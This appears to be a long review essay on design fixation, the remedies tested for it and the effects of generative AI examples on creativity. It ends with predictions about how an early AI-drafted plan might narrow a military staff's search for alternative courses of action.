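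In *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues conclude from several earlier studies that open contests produce higher average quality but substantially lower originality than blind contests. Imitation is a likely reason. In *On the Returns to Originality* (2017), Hofstetter, Misra and Nair examined every contest on crowdSPRING since the platform opened and found that later entrants tended to imitate the better-rated designs already submitted.

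This seems to contradict the pooled laboratory studies, in which examples made ideas more novel. The results may differ because of how many people see the same example. A rare idea is still rare if one designer in a hundred copies it, but a leading entry is no longer unusual once fifty competitors have copied it, even if each of them has moved away from what they would have drawn alone.

The designers' motives also differ. Jansson and Smith's students had no reason to copy a straw that leaked, whereas a contest designer who imitates a five-star entry is responding to good evidence about what the client wants. Some of the convergence in open contests is therefore strategy rather than fixation. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from ratings alone, because a designer who deliberately copies the top-rated entry may submit the same design as one who can think of nothing else.

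In *Design myopia and vicarious learning from good versus bad examples*, Riedl and Seidel found that contest designers who did not learn from others' work produced successively worse designs before they began to improve. Designers learned from evaluating good examples but generally not from bad ones.

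## What loosens fixation and what does not

The easiest remedy for fixation is to warn people about the example they are about to see. Riedl and Seidel's finding gives some reason to doubt that warnings work, and experiments on them have had mixed results. Other remedies teach people about fixation or change how they work, for instance by adding breaks or physical models.

### Warnings and instructions

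The clearest failure to loosen fixation comes from Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*. In their third experiment, 80 students drew creatures for an imaginary planet, and 60 of them first saw three examples with four legs, antennae and a tail. The researchers told 20 of those 60 that such examples restrict creativity, and asked them for ideas as different from the examples as possible. They asked another 20 for ideas like the examples, and gave the last 20 no special instruction.

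| Share of drawings with the feature | No examples | Examples only | Examples and warning | Examples and request for similar ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 16% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Four legs | 13% | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Antennae | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Average | 16% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

The warned students copied no less than those who saw the examples without a warning, and not significantly more. Smith and colleagues conclude that the copying was unintentional. That seems right, although the warning was also vague. Nobody told the students what the three examples had in common, so a student could draw a creature with a very different body and still give it a tail.

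Naming the feature to avoid might work better than asking for originality. Chrysikou and Weisberg eliminated fixation by telling students to avoid the example's faults, but describing the faults without this instruction was not enough.

However, Jansson and Smith explicitly told students not to use a straw, and straws still appeared in their designs. Their participants were engineering students, whereas Chrysikou and Weisberg tested people without design training, one at a time and on video. People watched that closely may follow instructions more carefully. Naming a fault probably helps people avoid it but doesn't guarantee that they will, and someone has to know about the fault beforehand.

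The largest test of instructions used 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, gave them ten minutes to think of ways people could avoid needing several bicycles as they grow. Most students saw a sketch of either a modular or a telescopic bicycle. The instructions ranged from "make sure you do not use features from this example" to "make sure you use" them. These are the results for the modular bicycle:

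| | No example | Forbidden to copy | Discouraged | No instruction | Encouraged | Required to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example features per idea | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Ideas that were bicycles | 60% | 85% | 89% | 90% | 95% | 84% |
| Ideas per student | 2.39 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

Telling students to copy the example bicycle's features increased copying, but telling them not to had no reliable effect. This was true for both example bicycles. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that positive instructions are more effective than negative ones. But students who saw an example and received no instruction used no more of its features than students who saw no example, so there was hardly any copying to prevent.

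The share of ideas that were not bicycles is more informative. It was 40 percent among students who saw no example (a rental scheme would count), and between 5 and 16 percent among those who had seen a drawing of a bicycle, whichever instruction they received. All the instructions concerned the example's features, so a student could follow even the strictest one by drawing a different bicycle. Part of the gap may come from presentation, because the control group again described many of its ideas only in words.

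Telling people what to do may change their designs more than telling them what to avoid. Students who were encouraged to use the telescopic bicycle's features produced fewer modular designs than students left to themselves, an average of 0.16 per student against 0.35. The difference was only marginally significant, and the researchers had not planned the comparison. Yilmaz, Seifert and Gonzalez (2010) reduced copying by telling people not to repeat the examples, but they had also given them a method for generating ideas, which the examples illustrated.

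An instruction can also come while people are working. In *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation*, people looked for ways to drop an egg from a building without breaking it. Whenever they proposed a common kind of solution, they were told to search for another path, and they came up with fewer typical ideas. Luchins's "Don't be blind" also came when people needed it, just before the first two-solution problem. Feedback like that in the egg study requires knowing which solutions are common. Researchers can learn that from earlier participants, but a staff facing a new problem has no such record.

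### Teaching people about fixation

Training is meant to help with examples whose faults nobody has identified yet. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) tested a 25-minute lecture on 12 teams of four master's students. Each team worked on Jansson and Smith's three problems, one per 20-minute session, with a faulty example each time. The teams heard the lecture after the first session and learned the Bad Ideas method before the third. In this method, people list deliberately bad ideas, work out what is wrong with each, and try to turn it into a good one. The order of the problems varied between teams, so each figure below comes from four teams.

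| Faults from the example, per design | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the lecture and Bad Ideas training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring cup | 1.11 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Coffee cup | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Bicycle rack | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| All problems | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Faults fell on all three problems after the lecture, and the overall drop was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The teams produced about as many designs as before (89 compared with 86). However, every team heard the lecture, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The teams also counted their own faults, which makes the figures less reliable.

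The improvement did not last on two of the three problems. In the third session, which began an hour after the lecture ended, the measuring-cup teams had almost as many faults per design as teams had before the lecture, and the coffee-cup teams had more. Howard and colleagues suggest that the students were tired or that the Bad Ideas method took too long, and the number of designs did fall to 80. The lecture's effect may also have worn off. A yearly course on fixation would probably do little for a staff.

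Surprisingly, a lecture helped even though Smith and colleagues' warning did not. One difference is that the lecture ended with three problems for students to try before they heard the answers. Many students presumably got stuck and so learned that they were prone to fixation themselves.

*Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) reports an online experiment that tested this idea directly. One group solved Luchins's jar problems and then learned whether they had missed the simpler solution. A second group read about the jar experiment and had to pass a quiz on fixation. A control group did arithmetic with the jar formula. Everyone then solved letter mazes in which a long path worked six times before a shorter one became available.

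On the two-solution maze, 26 of the 36 people who had experienced the jar problems (72 percent) kept to the long path, compared with 94 percent of those who had read about fixation and 92 percent of the control group. Experience helped, but most people who had it still fixated. Reading about fixation made no detectable difference, even though everyone in that group had passed the quiz. On the one-solution maze, failure rates did not differ significantly among the three groups.

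The benefit may also be narrower than it looks. The jars and the mazes have the same structure, so someone caught out by the first could have recognised the trick in the second without becoming more alert to fixation in general. The mazes also came immediately after the jars. The researchers excluded 59 of their 168 recruits for not completing the activities properly. Neroni and Crilly point out that their result fits interviews in which expert designers described reflecting on past fixation to guard against it in future. This is encouraging, but Linsey's workshop participants showed that designers are not always good judges of what has influenced them.

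### Breaks

If an example gets in the way because it is fresh in memory, a break should help. Smith and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which 91 students drew both creatures and toys. The students who were given examples saw both sets at the start, so they began the second task 23 minutes after seeing its examples.

Students who saw examples and drew creatures immediately used the examples' features 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 26 percent for those who drew them after the delay. But the control group's figure also fell, from 19 to 10 percent, when creatures came second. The gap between students who had seen examples and those who had not shrank only from 23 to 16 points, which could easily be chance. In the toy task, the examples' effect on the use of electronics was larger after the delay.

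That delay came before the students had started on the problem, so it tested forgetting rather than the effect of a break on someone who is stuck. *Give design a break* comes closer to testing that effect. Its industrial design students took a short break halfway through sketching, but the break did not reduce their fixation. Yurt (2025), in *Investigating the Role of Incubation in Design Creativity*, found no evidence that a break increased the variety or number of designs, though novelty improved in one of two task groups.

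Breaks did help with the picture puzzles that Smith and Blankenship used in 1989. A puzzle with a misleading clue may be easier to restart than a design, because a designer returns to a desk covered in sketches of the old idea. Smith recommends reconsidering a failed problem in a new context, which a break does not provide if the same drawing is still on the wall.

### Distant analogies and restated problems

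Restating a problem by function means describing what a solution must do without naming a device. "Design a peanut-shelling machine" might become "break a brittle layer and separate it from its contents", which is less likely to make someone think of a press. A distant analogy is something from another field that performs the same function. Perttula and Liikkanen suspect that an example causes fixation by changing how people understand the problem. If so, either method could help.

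Linsey and colleagues concluded that the analogies and other aids they gave ten of their workshop participants reduced fixation, though without a clear gain in variety. The ten received all the aids together, and one aid, a list of energy sources, named alternatives to petrol. Some participants may therefore have copied the list instead of the press. A separate experiment would have to test whether restating the problem by function helps on its own.

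Chan and colleagues' students produced more novel ideas after seeing patents from distant fields, but nobody had shown them a fixating example first, so the study shows that analogies can inspire people but didn't test whether they can free people from an example. Earlier work by Howard and colleagues casts some doubt on the importance of distance. Industrial teams who saw ideas from previous projects after 30 minutes of brainstorming produced more ideas, and more appropriate ones. It made no difference whether the ideas they saw came from the company's own industry (packaging) or from elsewhere.

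### Physical models

Youmans found in 2011 that designers who built physical prototypes fixated less on an example. A designer who builds a cup with a leaky straw can see it leak, which a drawing would not show. This resembles the chess result in which players abandoned a familiar move once they saw that it lost material.

Handling real jars did little to help Luchins and Luchins's participants, probably because the long method still worked. The same reasoning suggests that a model can expose a fault in the current idea but won't necessarily lead to a better one. Building a model also creates a risk of sunk cost, which should be smaller if the model is cheap and quick to make.

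### Whether groups fixate less than individuals

Groups may copy an example less than individuals do. In a toy-drawing experiment, people working alone copied more of the example's features than interacting groups did. Someone in a group may notice a copied feature that the person drawing has missed.

Groups can fixate too. Before the lecture, Howard and colleagues' teams of four produced 86 designs containing 76 instances of faults found in the examples, though some of these, such as a missing overflow device, might have occurred without an example. Vasconcelos and colleagues list a 2010 study of design teams by Fu, Cagan and Kotovsky among those in which people repeated features of flawed examples.

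Group members also give each other new examples to fixate on. Kohn and Smith found in 2011 that people brainstorming in groups produced fewer ideas when they saw other members' ideas. A useful test for a planning staff would therefore compare four officers talking together with four who work separately and then pool their ideas. The officers who talk together might remove more faults from a plan but produce fewer kinds of plan. Student groups also lack a commander, whose early preference could influence everyone else. The evidence gives a staff little reason to assume that having more members protects it from fixation.

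Because few of these experiments measured variety, the last column of the table is mostly empty.

| Remedy | Evidence | Less copying? | More variety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Smith and colleagues, 80 students | No | Not measured |
| Instruction to avoid the example's features | Vasconcelos and colleagues, 303 students | No, but there was little to reduce | No, most ideas were still bicycles |
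| Instruction to avoid named faults | Jansson and Smith; Chrysikou and Weisberg | No in the first, yes in the second | Not measured |
| Lecture on fixation | Howard and colleagues, 12 teams | Yes, perhaps briefly | Not measured |
| Experiencing one's own fixation | Neroni and Crilly, 109 people | Less reuse of a practised method | Not measured |
| Break | Smith and colleagues; *Give design a break*; Yurt | No in the first two | No in the third |
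| Analogies and other aids together | Linsey and colleagues, 10 people with the aids | Yes | No clear gain |
| Restating the problem by function | No separate test | Unknown | Unknown |
| Physical models | Youmans | Yes | Unclear |
| Group work | Toy-drawing experiment; Kohn and Smith | Yes in the first | Unclear, but fewer ideas in the second |

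## What changes when the example comes from a generative model

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers chose the example and gave the same one to everyone who received one. A generative model makes an example from the user's prompt, and the user can ask for another if they dislike it. Researchers have studied its effect on fixation mostly with image generators, because raters can count copied features in a sketch much as Jansson and Smith did.

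### The first widely cited test

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch ideas for a chatbot avatar that should seem kind, loving, caring and intelligent. Everyone first saw the same example, a robot that the researchers had drawn themselves, with 14 distinctive features. For the next 20 minutes, one group of 20 worked without further support, another could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney, a program that turns a written prompt into four pictures.

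Two raters counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch and sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds. The table converts the researchers' statistical estimates into everyday units. The figures in brackets are the probability that the tool led to a worse result than having no support.

| | No support | Image search | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example features per sketch | 3.3 | 4.6 (98%) | 4.9 (99%) |
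| Number of sketches | – | 39% fewer (98%) | 19% fewer (76%) |
| Kinds of sketch beyond the first | – | 32% fewer (92%) | 25% fewer (86%) |
| Originality (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.85 (80%) | 0.83 (97%) |

The increase in copying is well supported, but it is not specific to AI. Image search increased copying almost as much, and the difference between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The losses in fluency and variety are less certain for Midjourney than for image search. Midjourney users drew 92 of the 277 sketches, about a third, and the tool had no clear effect on fluency once the researchers accounted for the time people spent sketching. Originality probably fell, but only by a tiny amount.

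The experiment is also narrower than its title suggests. People had drawn the fixating example, so the experiment tests whether an image generator reduces designers' fixation on an example they have already seen. It does not compare an AI-made example with a human-made one or with no example.

Participants wrote 117 Midjourney prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 44 percent contained a word from the brief and 57 percent mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney returned what they asked for, and 44 percent of its pictures showed humanoid robots similar to the example. The more of the example's features the pictures contained, the more appeared in the participant's next sketch (a rank correlation of 0.56). The pictures may have caused the copying, but a participant already set on a robot would also ask for robots and then draw one.

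A few people moved away from the example robot but fixated on something else. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney, sketched a woman's face, and then drew more versions of it that closely resembled Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. Their score could not detect it because a woman's face shares few features with the robot. A study of AI-made examples therefore has to compare people's work with the model's output as well as with the original example.

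They used Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023. Later generators follow long instructions much better, which could help people ask for something unusual but could also give them a more convincing image of a robot.

### Experiments that found a benefit or little change

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports two larger experiments and reaches a more favourable conclusion about the search for ideas. In the first, 192 students, 84 of them design majors, made a poster to promote a rural county. They spent about 10 minutes on ideas and 27 on the final poster. One group had an image generator for the ideas, one for the final poster, one for both and one for neither. The second experiment divided 120 professional designers into the same four groups to make an advertisement for a real competition, with Midjourney V6.1 as the image generator.

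A panel of professionals rated novelty from 1 to 7. At the ideas stage, students with the generator scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than students without it, and the difference among professionals was about 2.7 points. Participants with the generator also tried more ideas, and the average number among professionals rose from 1.9 to 3.7. The researchers conclude that the generator reduced fixation for both experts and novices.

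The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the 2024 one. The poster experiments included no count of copied features, although the students had all seen sample posters beforehand. The novelty ratings may also favour the generator, because at this stage people working without it would mostly have had preliminary sketches to submit, while those using it could submit a finished picture. By the final design, the professionals' advantage had shrunk from 2.7 points to about 1.6, which suggests that some of the early lead came from polish.

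Trying more ideas also did not lead people to keep more. They took about one idea into the second stage whether or not they used the generator (among the professionals, 1.15 with it and 1.08 without). They had little reason to keep others because the task required a single final design. The experiments therefore show that a generator can widen the range of ideas designers look at, but not that it gives them a wider set of developed alternatives.

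The generator was less useful for finishing the work. Design students who had it only for the final poster took about 12 minutes longer than those without it and did not reliably gain in novelty, though students from other subjects did. Professionals also took longer with it, by about 15 minutes, and had no reliable gain. The researchers attribute this to the Einstellung effect, because the professionals made more revisions with the generator (16.3 compared with 13.0), apparently to fit its output to their usual way of working.

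The designers' revisions are weak evidence of an Einstellung effect. In the chess and jar experiments, a familiar method made people stop searching too early, whereas these designers kept working. They may have been correcting faults that less experienced people did not notice. To show the effect, the researchers would need to identify a better solution that the designers could find when their usual method was unavailable.

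Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that briefly using generative AI did not broadly affect participants' creative thinking. Divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, did increase among people new to these tools compared with those who had used them before. This result comes from a subgroup analysis, so it needs testing in another experiment before it can be treated as a finding about beginners.

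### Interfaces that delay or roughen the picture

A chatbot asked for a poster usually returns a finished one straight away. Wen, Phung and colleagues (*Exploration vs. Fixation*, 2025) suspected that this makes people settle too early, so they built HAICo, which separates exploring ideas from refining them. In the exploration mode, the user describes the task and gets a grid of short idea cards that draw on distant subjects such as mythology, historical events and internet memes. The user can edit these cards or write new ones. HAICo makes a full picture only when the user chooses a card. In the refinement mode, the user asks for a change and selects from several interpretations of it. Users can switch between the modes at any time.

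The researchers had 24 people make posters for causes such as spending less time on phones, one set with HAICo and another with ChatGPT. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same OpenAI image models. Most participants worked or studied in computing, and none had formal training in art or design.

| Average per person | ChatGPT | HAICo |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas turned into pictures | 2.04 | 2.88 |
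| Refinement prompts per idea | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Novelty of final posters (1–5) | 2.41 | 3.22 |
| Difference among a person's posters (higher = more varied) | 0.36 | 0.48 |

People made about as many posters with each system, and the posters were about equally useful, so the extra novelty had no obvious downside. The way a model presents its ideas can evidently matter even when the model stays the same.

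It is less clear that HAICo reduced fixation. No participants worked without AI, so HAICo users may still have explored less than they would have on their own. The researchers also did not measure copying. Part of the gain in novelty may also have come from the model. HAICo prompted it to make remote associations, which in a separate test produced more varied ideas than asking for creative and diverse ones. Two participants said they felt more like curators of the system's ideas than authors. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one part of the approach, such as seeing ideas before pictures.

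Other tool designers have tried making the pictures less polished. *Inkspire* (2025) describes a tool that shows AI images as rougher, lower-resolution versions, because earlier research had linked detailed images to more fixation. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, gave nine design students a tool that turned their drawings into sketchy pictures. The students produced 68 mascot designs when they prompted it by drawing and 55 when they prompted it with text. The evidence on the variety of the designs was inconclusive, and the students strongly preferred prompting with text. The instruction to keep pictures sketchy applied only when the students drew, so the study could not separate the effect of rough pictures from the effect of drawing.

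A third approach tries to widen what the model offers. *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) simulates members of an audience, each with their own background and tastes, and has them produce separate pictures from the same brief. These pictures were more varied than those from a generic assistant, but the simulated groups recovered only part of the diversity of comparable groups of people. Comments from 16 creative professionals who used the system in a qualitative study suggest that it helped them overcome fixation. Linsey's workshop participants misjudged how an example had influenced them, so these comments need support from a study of what people produce.

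### Choosing among several variations

Image generators commonly show several pictures at once, which should make it easier to avoid fixating on one, but people may still choose the most conventional. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters that ranged from sparse to crowded and asked which they liked most. Despite the paper's title, the posters were not AI-generated. The researchers made them by hand to control the differences.

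Some sets of posters covered the full range of styles, while others covered only styles close to the middle. People chose one of two designated central posters 56 percent of the time when the set was wide and 34 percent when it was narrow. Chen and Jiao conclude that a more varied set pushes people further towards the middle, perhaps because they unconsciously form an impression of the average.

The difference may come from how the researchers counted central choices. Each narrow set contained four posters at the central position, but only two counted as central. If people liked the other two equally well, they chose a central style 68 percent of the time in the narrow sets, more often than in the wide ones. The same problem affects a second task, in which people picked the poster that best represented each set.

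The result for the wide sets is more secure, because chance alone would give 25 percent. It could reflect a pull towards the average or a habit of avoiding extremes, which Chen and Jiao also consider, or people may find moderately busy posters more attractive. In any of these cases, giving people a wide choice does not guarantee that they will pick an unusual option. This problem differs from design fixation because it concerns how people choose among the options they see, whereas design fixation limits the new ones they can think of.

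### Whether the models fixate too

Language models may also fixate. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they can behave as if fixated because each word they generate depends on the words before it. If a list of fitness products starts with a progress tracker, for instance, later products may also track progress. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to loosen fixation in Gemini, GPT, Grok, Qwen and Llama models. On classic briefs from the literature, Grok produced about 22 ideas on average and Llama fewer than 10, yet Llama scored highest for diversity and novelty. None of the five models scored above its own overall average there on either measure, perhaps because well-known briefs tend to draw familiar answers. These scores describe the range of a model's ideas, so they bear more on design fixation than on the Einstellung effect. Testing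 for the Einstellung effect would require something like Luchins's one-solution problem, built from a problem that the models know well.

### How a model's example differs from earlier ones

A model's example is a solution to the user's own problem. Jansson and Smith's examples were too, but a designer looking for precedents would usually find solutions to somewhat different problems and have to adapt them, which at least requires noticing what is different. The older findings on near patents and on adequate chess moves suggest that a closer fit should strengthen fixation. The example may also fit less well than it appears to, because the model only has the user's description to work from. Many of the 2024 participants wrote the idea of a robot into the prompt themselves.

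The example is also complete and polished. People tend to copy more from detailed examples, though the effect of completeness itself remains untested. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* argues that today's photorealistic images have far more authority than the rough sketches in the first fixation experiments. This is plausible, but the article is a commentary and does not test the claim. Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, watched 14 people redesign health apps with Figma Make, which turns written requests into working screens. Participants often kept or adapted features they had not requested. They may have kept some because they were good, so this is not necessarily fixation, but a finished design gives people more to accept by default than a rough idea does.

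The low effort of generating an example could reduce fixation or increase it. If sunk cost contributes to fixation, people should find it easier to abandon something that took only a sentence to produce. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* similarly argues that designers become less attached to ideas when they evaluate them instead of creating them. But if fixation comes from memory, a picture seen a moment ago will get in the way however little effort it took. Getting an answer so easily also makes searching for another one by hand seem harder in comparison. And the effort grows if people keep refining the same picture, as ChatGPT users did in the HAICo study, with about three further prompts for each idea.

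Being able to replace the example immediately should weaken fixation if the replacement is different. In Siangliulue's experiment, people who requested examples when they wanted them had the most novel ideas. But a designer who rejects one robot and types "caring robot" will get another robot. Replacement can also be slow, and Bhat and colleagues found that waiting for the tool affected how freely people tried changes.

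The last difference is that a model tends to give different people similar examples. De Freitas and colleagues explain that separate sessions draw on the same training material, and later training on human preferences can push models further towards typical answers. This can reduce variety across a group even if each person has more ideas than before, though it should not make any one person more fixated. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes researchers who compare this to the classic fixation effects, amplified by the number of people using the same models at the same time. They found a small but significant fall in the diversity of ideas in real-world material such as published essays and artworks.

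It may be easier to change what the model offers than how people respond to it. De Freitas and colleagues report that models produce more varied ideas when told to list short ideas, then make them bolder and more distinct before developing any. The same procedure has almost no effect on people. Asking the model to answer as different people can also make its ideas vary more between sessions. Without such measures, two teams that never speak may start from nearly the same idea, and anyone comparing their designs could mistake the resemblance for independent agreement.

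## What the experiments predict for a staff shown a complete plan early

None of the experiments described so far tested a military staff, so applying their results to one requires some interpretation. An invented example makes the predictions specific enough to test.

A brigade has 24 hours to cross a river and seize a road junction on the far side. Before its staff has developed any courses of action, a language model supplies a complete draft plan. In the draft, engineers build a floating bridge beside an old mill, where both banks are firm and a road runs down to the water. The tanks cross first behind artillery smoke, while a small force farther south pretends to prepare another crossing.

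The draft's main crossing is sound, but the fuel trucks cross last, about ten hours after the first tanks, and the tanks will run low on fuel after eight hours. Nobody will notice this without comparing the crossing times in one part of the draft with the fuel estimate in another. The draft also leaves out a better plan, which uses a lightly guarded railway bridge upstream. Infantry could cross near it in boats at night, capture the far end from behind and open the bridge to the tanks.

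Each prediction compares this staff with an equally capable one that has the same orders, maps and time but no draft. The comparison matters because the mill is such an obvious place to cross that many staffs would choose it without a draft. Each prediction also has a grade for how well it should transfer from the laboratory. A grade of good means that several experiments found the effect, some of them with professionals or groups. Fair means that the evidence is thinner, or that planning differs from the laboratory task in an important way. Poor means that the prediction is little more than a plausible guess.

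### The staff's own alternatives

The best-supported prediction is that the draft's features, including its fault, will reappear in the staff's alternative COAs. One might cross north of the mill and another south of it, but both would use a floating bridge and send the fuel trucks last. The placement of the fuel trucks would be the clearer sign of fixation, because a staff could have good reasons to choose a floating bridge but no good reason to let its tanks run out of fuel.

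This prediction should transfer well. Linsey and colleagues found that design academics copied a petrol engine that clearly did not suit the setting, and Howard and colleagues found that students copied faults although they worked in teams. Linsey and colleagues also cite earlier findings that common solutions cause more fixation than unusual ones. A model that works from doctrine will probably suggest a conventional solution, such as a bridge where the road already meets the river.

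Professional projects also offer some support. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) reviews case studies of design work, including one about a new train. Its engineers had kept the buffers that locomotives and carriages need when railway staff shunt them separately, although the new train was permanently coupled. The chief engineer acknowledged that they had overlooked this until Kenneth Grange, the industrial designer, reconsidered what the train had to do. The parallel is loose because the buffers came from the engineers' own tradition, not from an example someone had given them. But the case shows that a useless feature can survive in a large project full of specialists.

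Specialists should still catch some faults, and a logistics officer would probably notice a wrong fuel estimate. The fault in the draft is harder to catch because the operations officer checks the crossing times, the logistics officer checks the fuel, and each part is correct by itself.

The experiments predict that copying from a draft will reduce the variety of a staff's COAs but not their number. If the commander asks for three, staffs with and without the draft will both deliver three. The staff without it might propose a floating bridge at the mill, an attack on the railway bridge, and a crossing through a neighbouring brigade's sector. The staff with it might propose three floating bridges that differ in their phasing and reserves, which could be enough to pass the distinguishability test.

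The prediction about variety deserves only a fair grade. Sio and colleagues found fewer categories of idea when they pooled design studies, but the experiments closest to an early, unrequested draft did not find a reliable drop. Staffs also have less variety to lose than doctrine implies. Drawing on their experience teaching Norwegian officers, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) write in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* that student teams often converge quickly on similar COAs when they follow standard procedures. If an ordinary staff's three COAs contain only one or two kinds of plan, a draft cannot reduce their variety much.

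A draft could even push a staff towards less obvious plans. Perttula and Liikkanen argued that an example can use up the common ideas without changing how people think. A staff that already has a plan for the mill, and must produce different ones, may look upstream sooner than a staff that starts without a plan. To test this, researchers should count the kinds of plan in everything that reaches the commander, including the draft. If they leave the draft out, they will penalise a staff for not repeating a plan it already has.

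The number of COAs is even less informative when machines also write the alternatives, because 300 of them could be different schedules for the same floating bridge. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment, human staff generated three COAs in about 16 minutes while AI tools generated ten in about eight seconds. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. These were plans for striking targets with given aircraft and weapons, a much smaller task than moving a brigade.

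### What the staff looks for

A staff should find the railway bridge less often after seeing an adequate draft than after seeing a visibly bad one. If a second version of the draft put the floating bridge below a cliff that no tank can climb, the staff would probably reject it within minutes and look for another crossing. They have no such reason to look when the draft puts the bridge at the mill. Similarly, in Sheridan and Reingold's study, a familiar chess move that helped a little kept half the experts from finding a better one.

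The grade is fair because the chess result compares one position with three others and the design studies complicate it. The academics in Linsey's study copied features of the peanut press despite its obvious faults. The two findings are consistent if people who reject a plan as a whole still copy parts of it. A staff might reject the crossing below the cliff, search the whole river for a better site, and still send the fuel trucks last, as the plan did. The prediction therefore covers only the search for a better plan, not the copying of details.

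How strongly a draft holds a staff's attention also depends on whether the staff can see its flaws. Chess players can often calculate why a move is bad in seconds, but a staff may not learn that a road is too soft for tanks until an engineer has inspected it. Until then, a bad draft that looks reasonable is likely to hold their attention as well as a good one does.

Bilalić and colleagues tracked eye movements in chess and found that players kept looking at the squares of the familiar solution while they believed they were searching for another. A staff does much of its looking by asking for information, so its reconnaissance requests should show the same bias. After reading a draft that crosses the river at the mill, officers might send drones there, ask engineers about the slope of the banks, and have analysts estimate how many enemy troops could reach it, without asking about the railway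 bridge. They would still sincerely say that they had considered the whole river.

This effect could be larger in planning than in chess. A chess player has all the necessary information on the board and can look at four ignored squares at any time. A staff has a limited number of patrols and drones, and a patrol at the mill cannot also be at the railway bridge. Because the draft determined which evidence the staff collected, the staff will have good information about the mill and almost none about the alternative when it compares COAs. Even if the staff compares them fairly on that evidence, the alternative will look risky partly because nobody has gone to see it.

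Even so, the prediction gets only a fair grade, because the chess evidence comes from very few players and the anagram study did not match it. The staff also has good reason to study a crossing site closely once the commander has picked it, so only requests made before that decision can count as evidence of fixation.

AI need not narrow the search for information. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model flags an odd formation of enemy vehicles, and soldiers then develop several explanations and look for evidence to distinguish between them. A similar tool could draw a staff's attention to the thinly guarded railway bridge. The prediction of a narrower search applies to a finished plan, which gives officers something to confirm, and may not apply to a system that flags unexpected observations.

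### Experience, repeated success and starting again

An experienced staff shown the draft should find the railway bridge more often than an inexperienced staff shown it, but less often than an equally experienced staff working without it. Similarly, the stronger chess experts found the short mate more often, but many still missed it.

Experience is much harder to measure in planning than in chess, where a rating summarises many games with clear results. An officer with 25 years of service and several successful commands may never have crossed a defended river, and that experience may not help the officer find the railway bridge. The evidence from design on whether experts fixate less is also mixed. The claim that experience does not remove fixation seems fairly safe, but the claim that it reduces fixation applies mainly to officers who have solved similar problems before, so the prediction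 as a whole gets a fair grade.

A draft may therefore matter most in the subjects officers know least about. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students at the US Marine Corps' staff college were more likely to use a language model when working outside their own specialities. An artillery officer filling in as a logistics planner has more reason to consult the draft and is less likely to notice that the fuel trucks in it arrive late.

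Repeated success with the tool should strengthen fixation, but this prediction combines two effects, a mental set and over-trust. If the last ten drafts all proposed a floating bridge beside a road, and all ten worked, the staff has had practice close to what Luchins gave participants in his jar experiments. If ten successful drafts each proposed a different kind of operation, the staff may come to trust the tool too much, but it has not practised any one solution, so the jar experiments give no reason to expect a mental set.

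The water-jar evidence therefore supports a fair grade when the drafts resemble each other and a poor one when they do not. Crooks and McNeil's results also suggest which effect would appear first, because people needed far less practice to start overlooking a better method than to have trouble replacing one that had failed. By analogy, a few successes might stop a staff from looking past an adequate draft, but it could take many more before the staff struggled to plan without a floating bridge after the enemy had destroyed the bridging equipment.

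Trust in planning tools can grow quickly. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that many operators in the 2025 Nellis experiment began as sceptics and grew more confident as they used the tools. That confidence is a reasonable response to useful software, but it could lead a staff to start every plan from a machine draft, and they would then rarely see what they would have thought of without one.

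Suppose the commander discovers after two hours that the draft relied on an outdated map and orders the staff to discard it. The chess results predict that the staff will then take longer to find another plan than a staff that never saw the draft. Once the familiar mate stopped working, players who had seen it took about twice as long as fresh players to find the short one. All of them did find it, so the discarded draft will probably delay the staff but not stop it from finding another plan.

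The delay could be longer for a staff than for the chess players. In the chess position, the researchers had moved a bishop so that the old solution no longer worked. A plan to cross at the mill could still work after the staff discards it, and officers who remember it will have trouble ignoring it. However, part of the delay in chess may have been time players spent working out what had changed on the board. The prediction is graded fair. Because a staff cannot unsee a plan, the prediction supports the advice in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) to think about a problem before consulting the model.

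### When a fixated staff still does better

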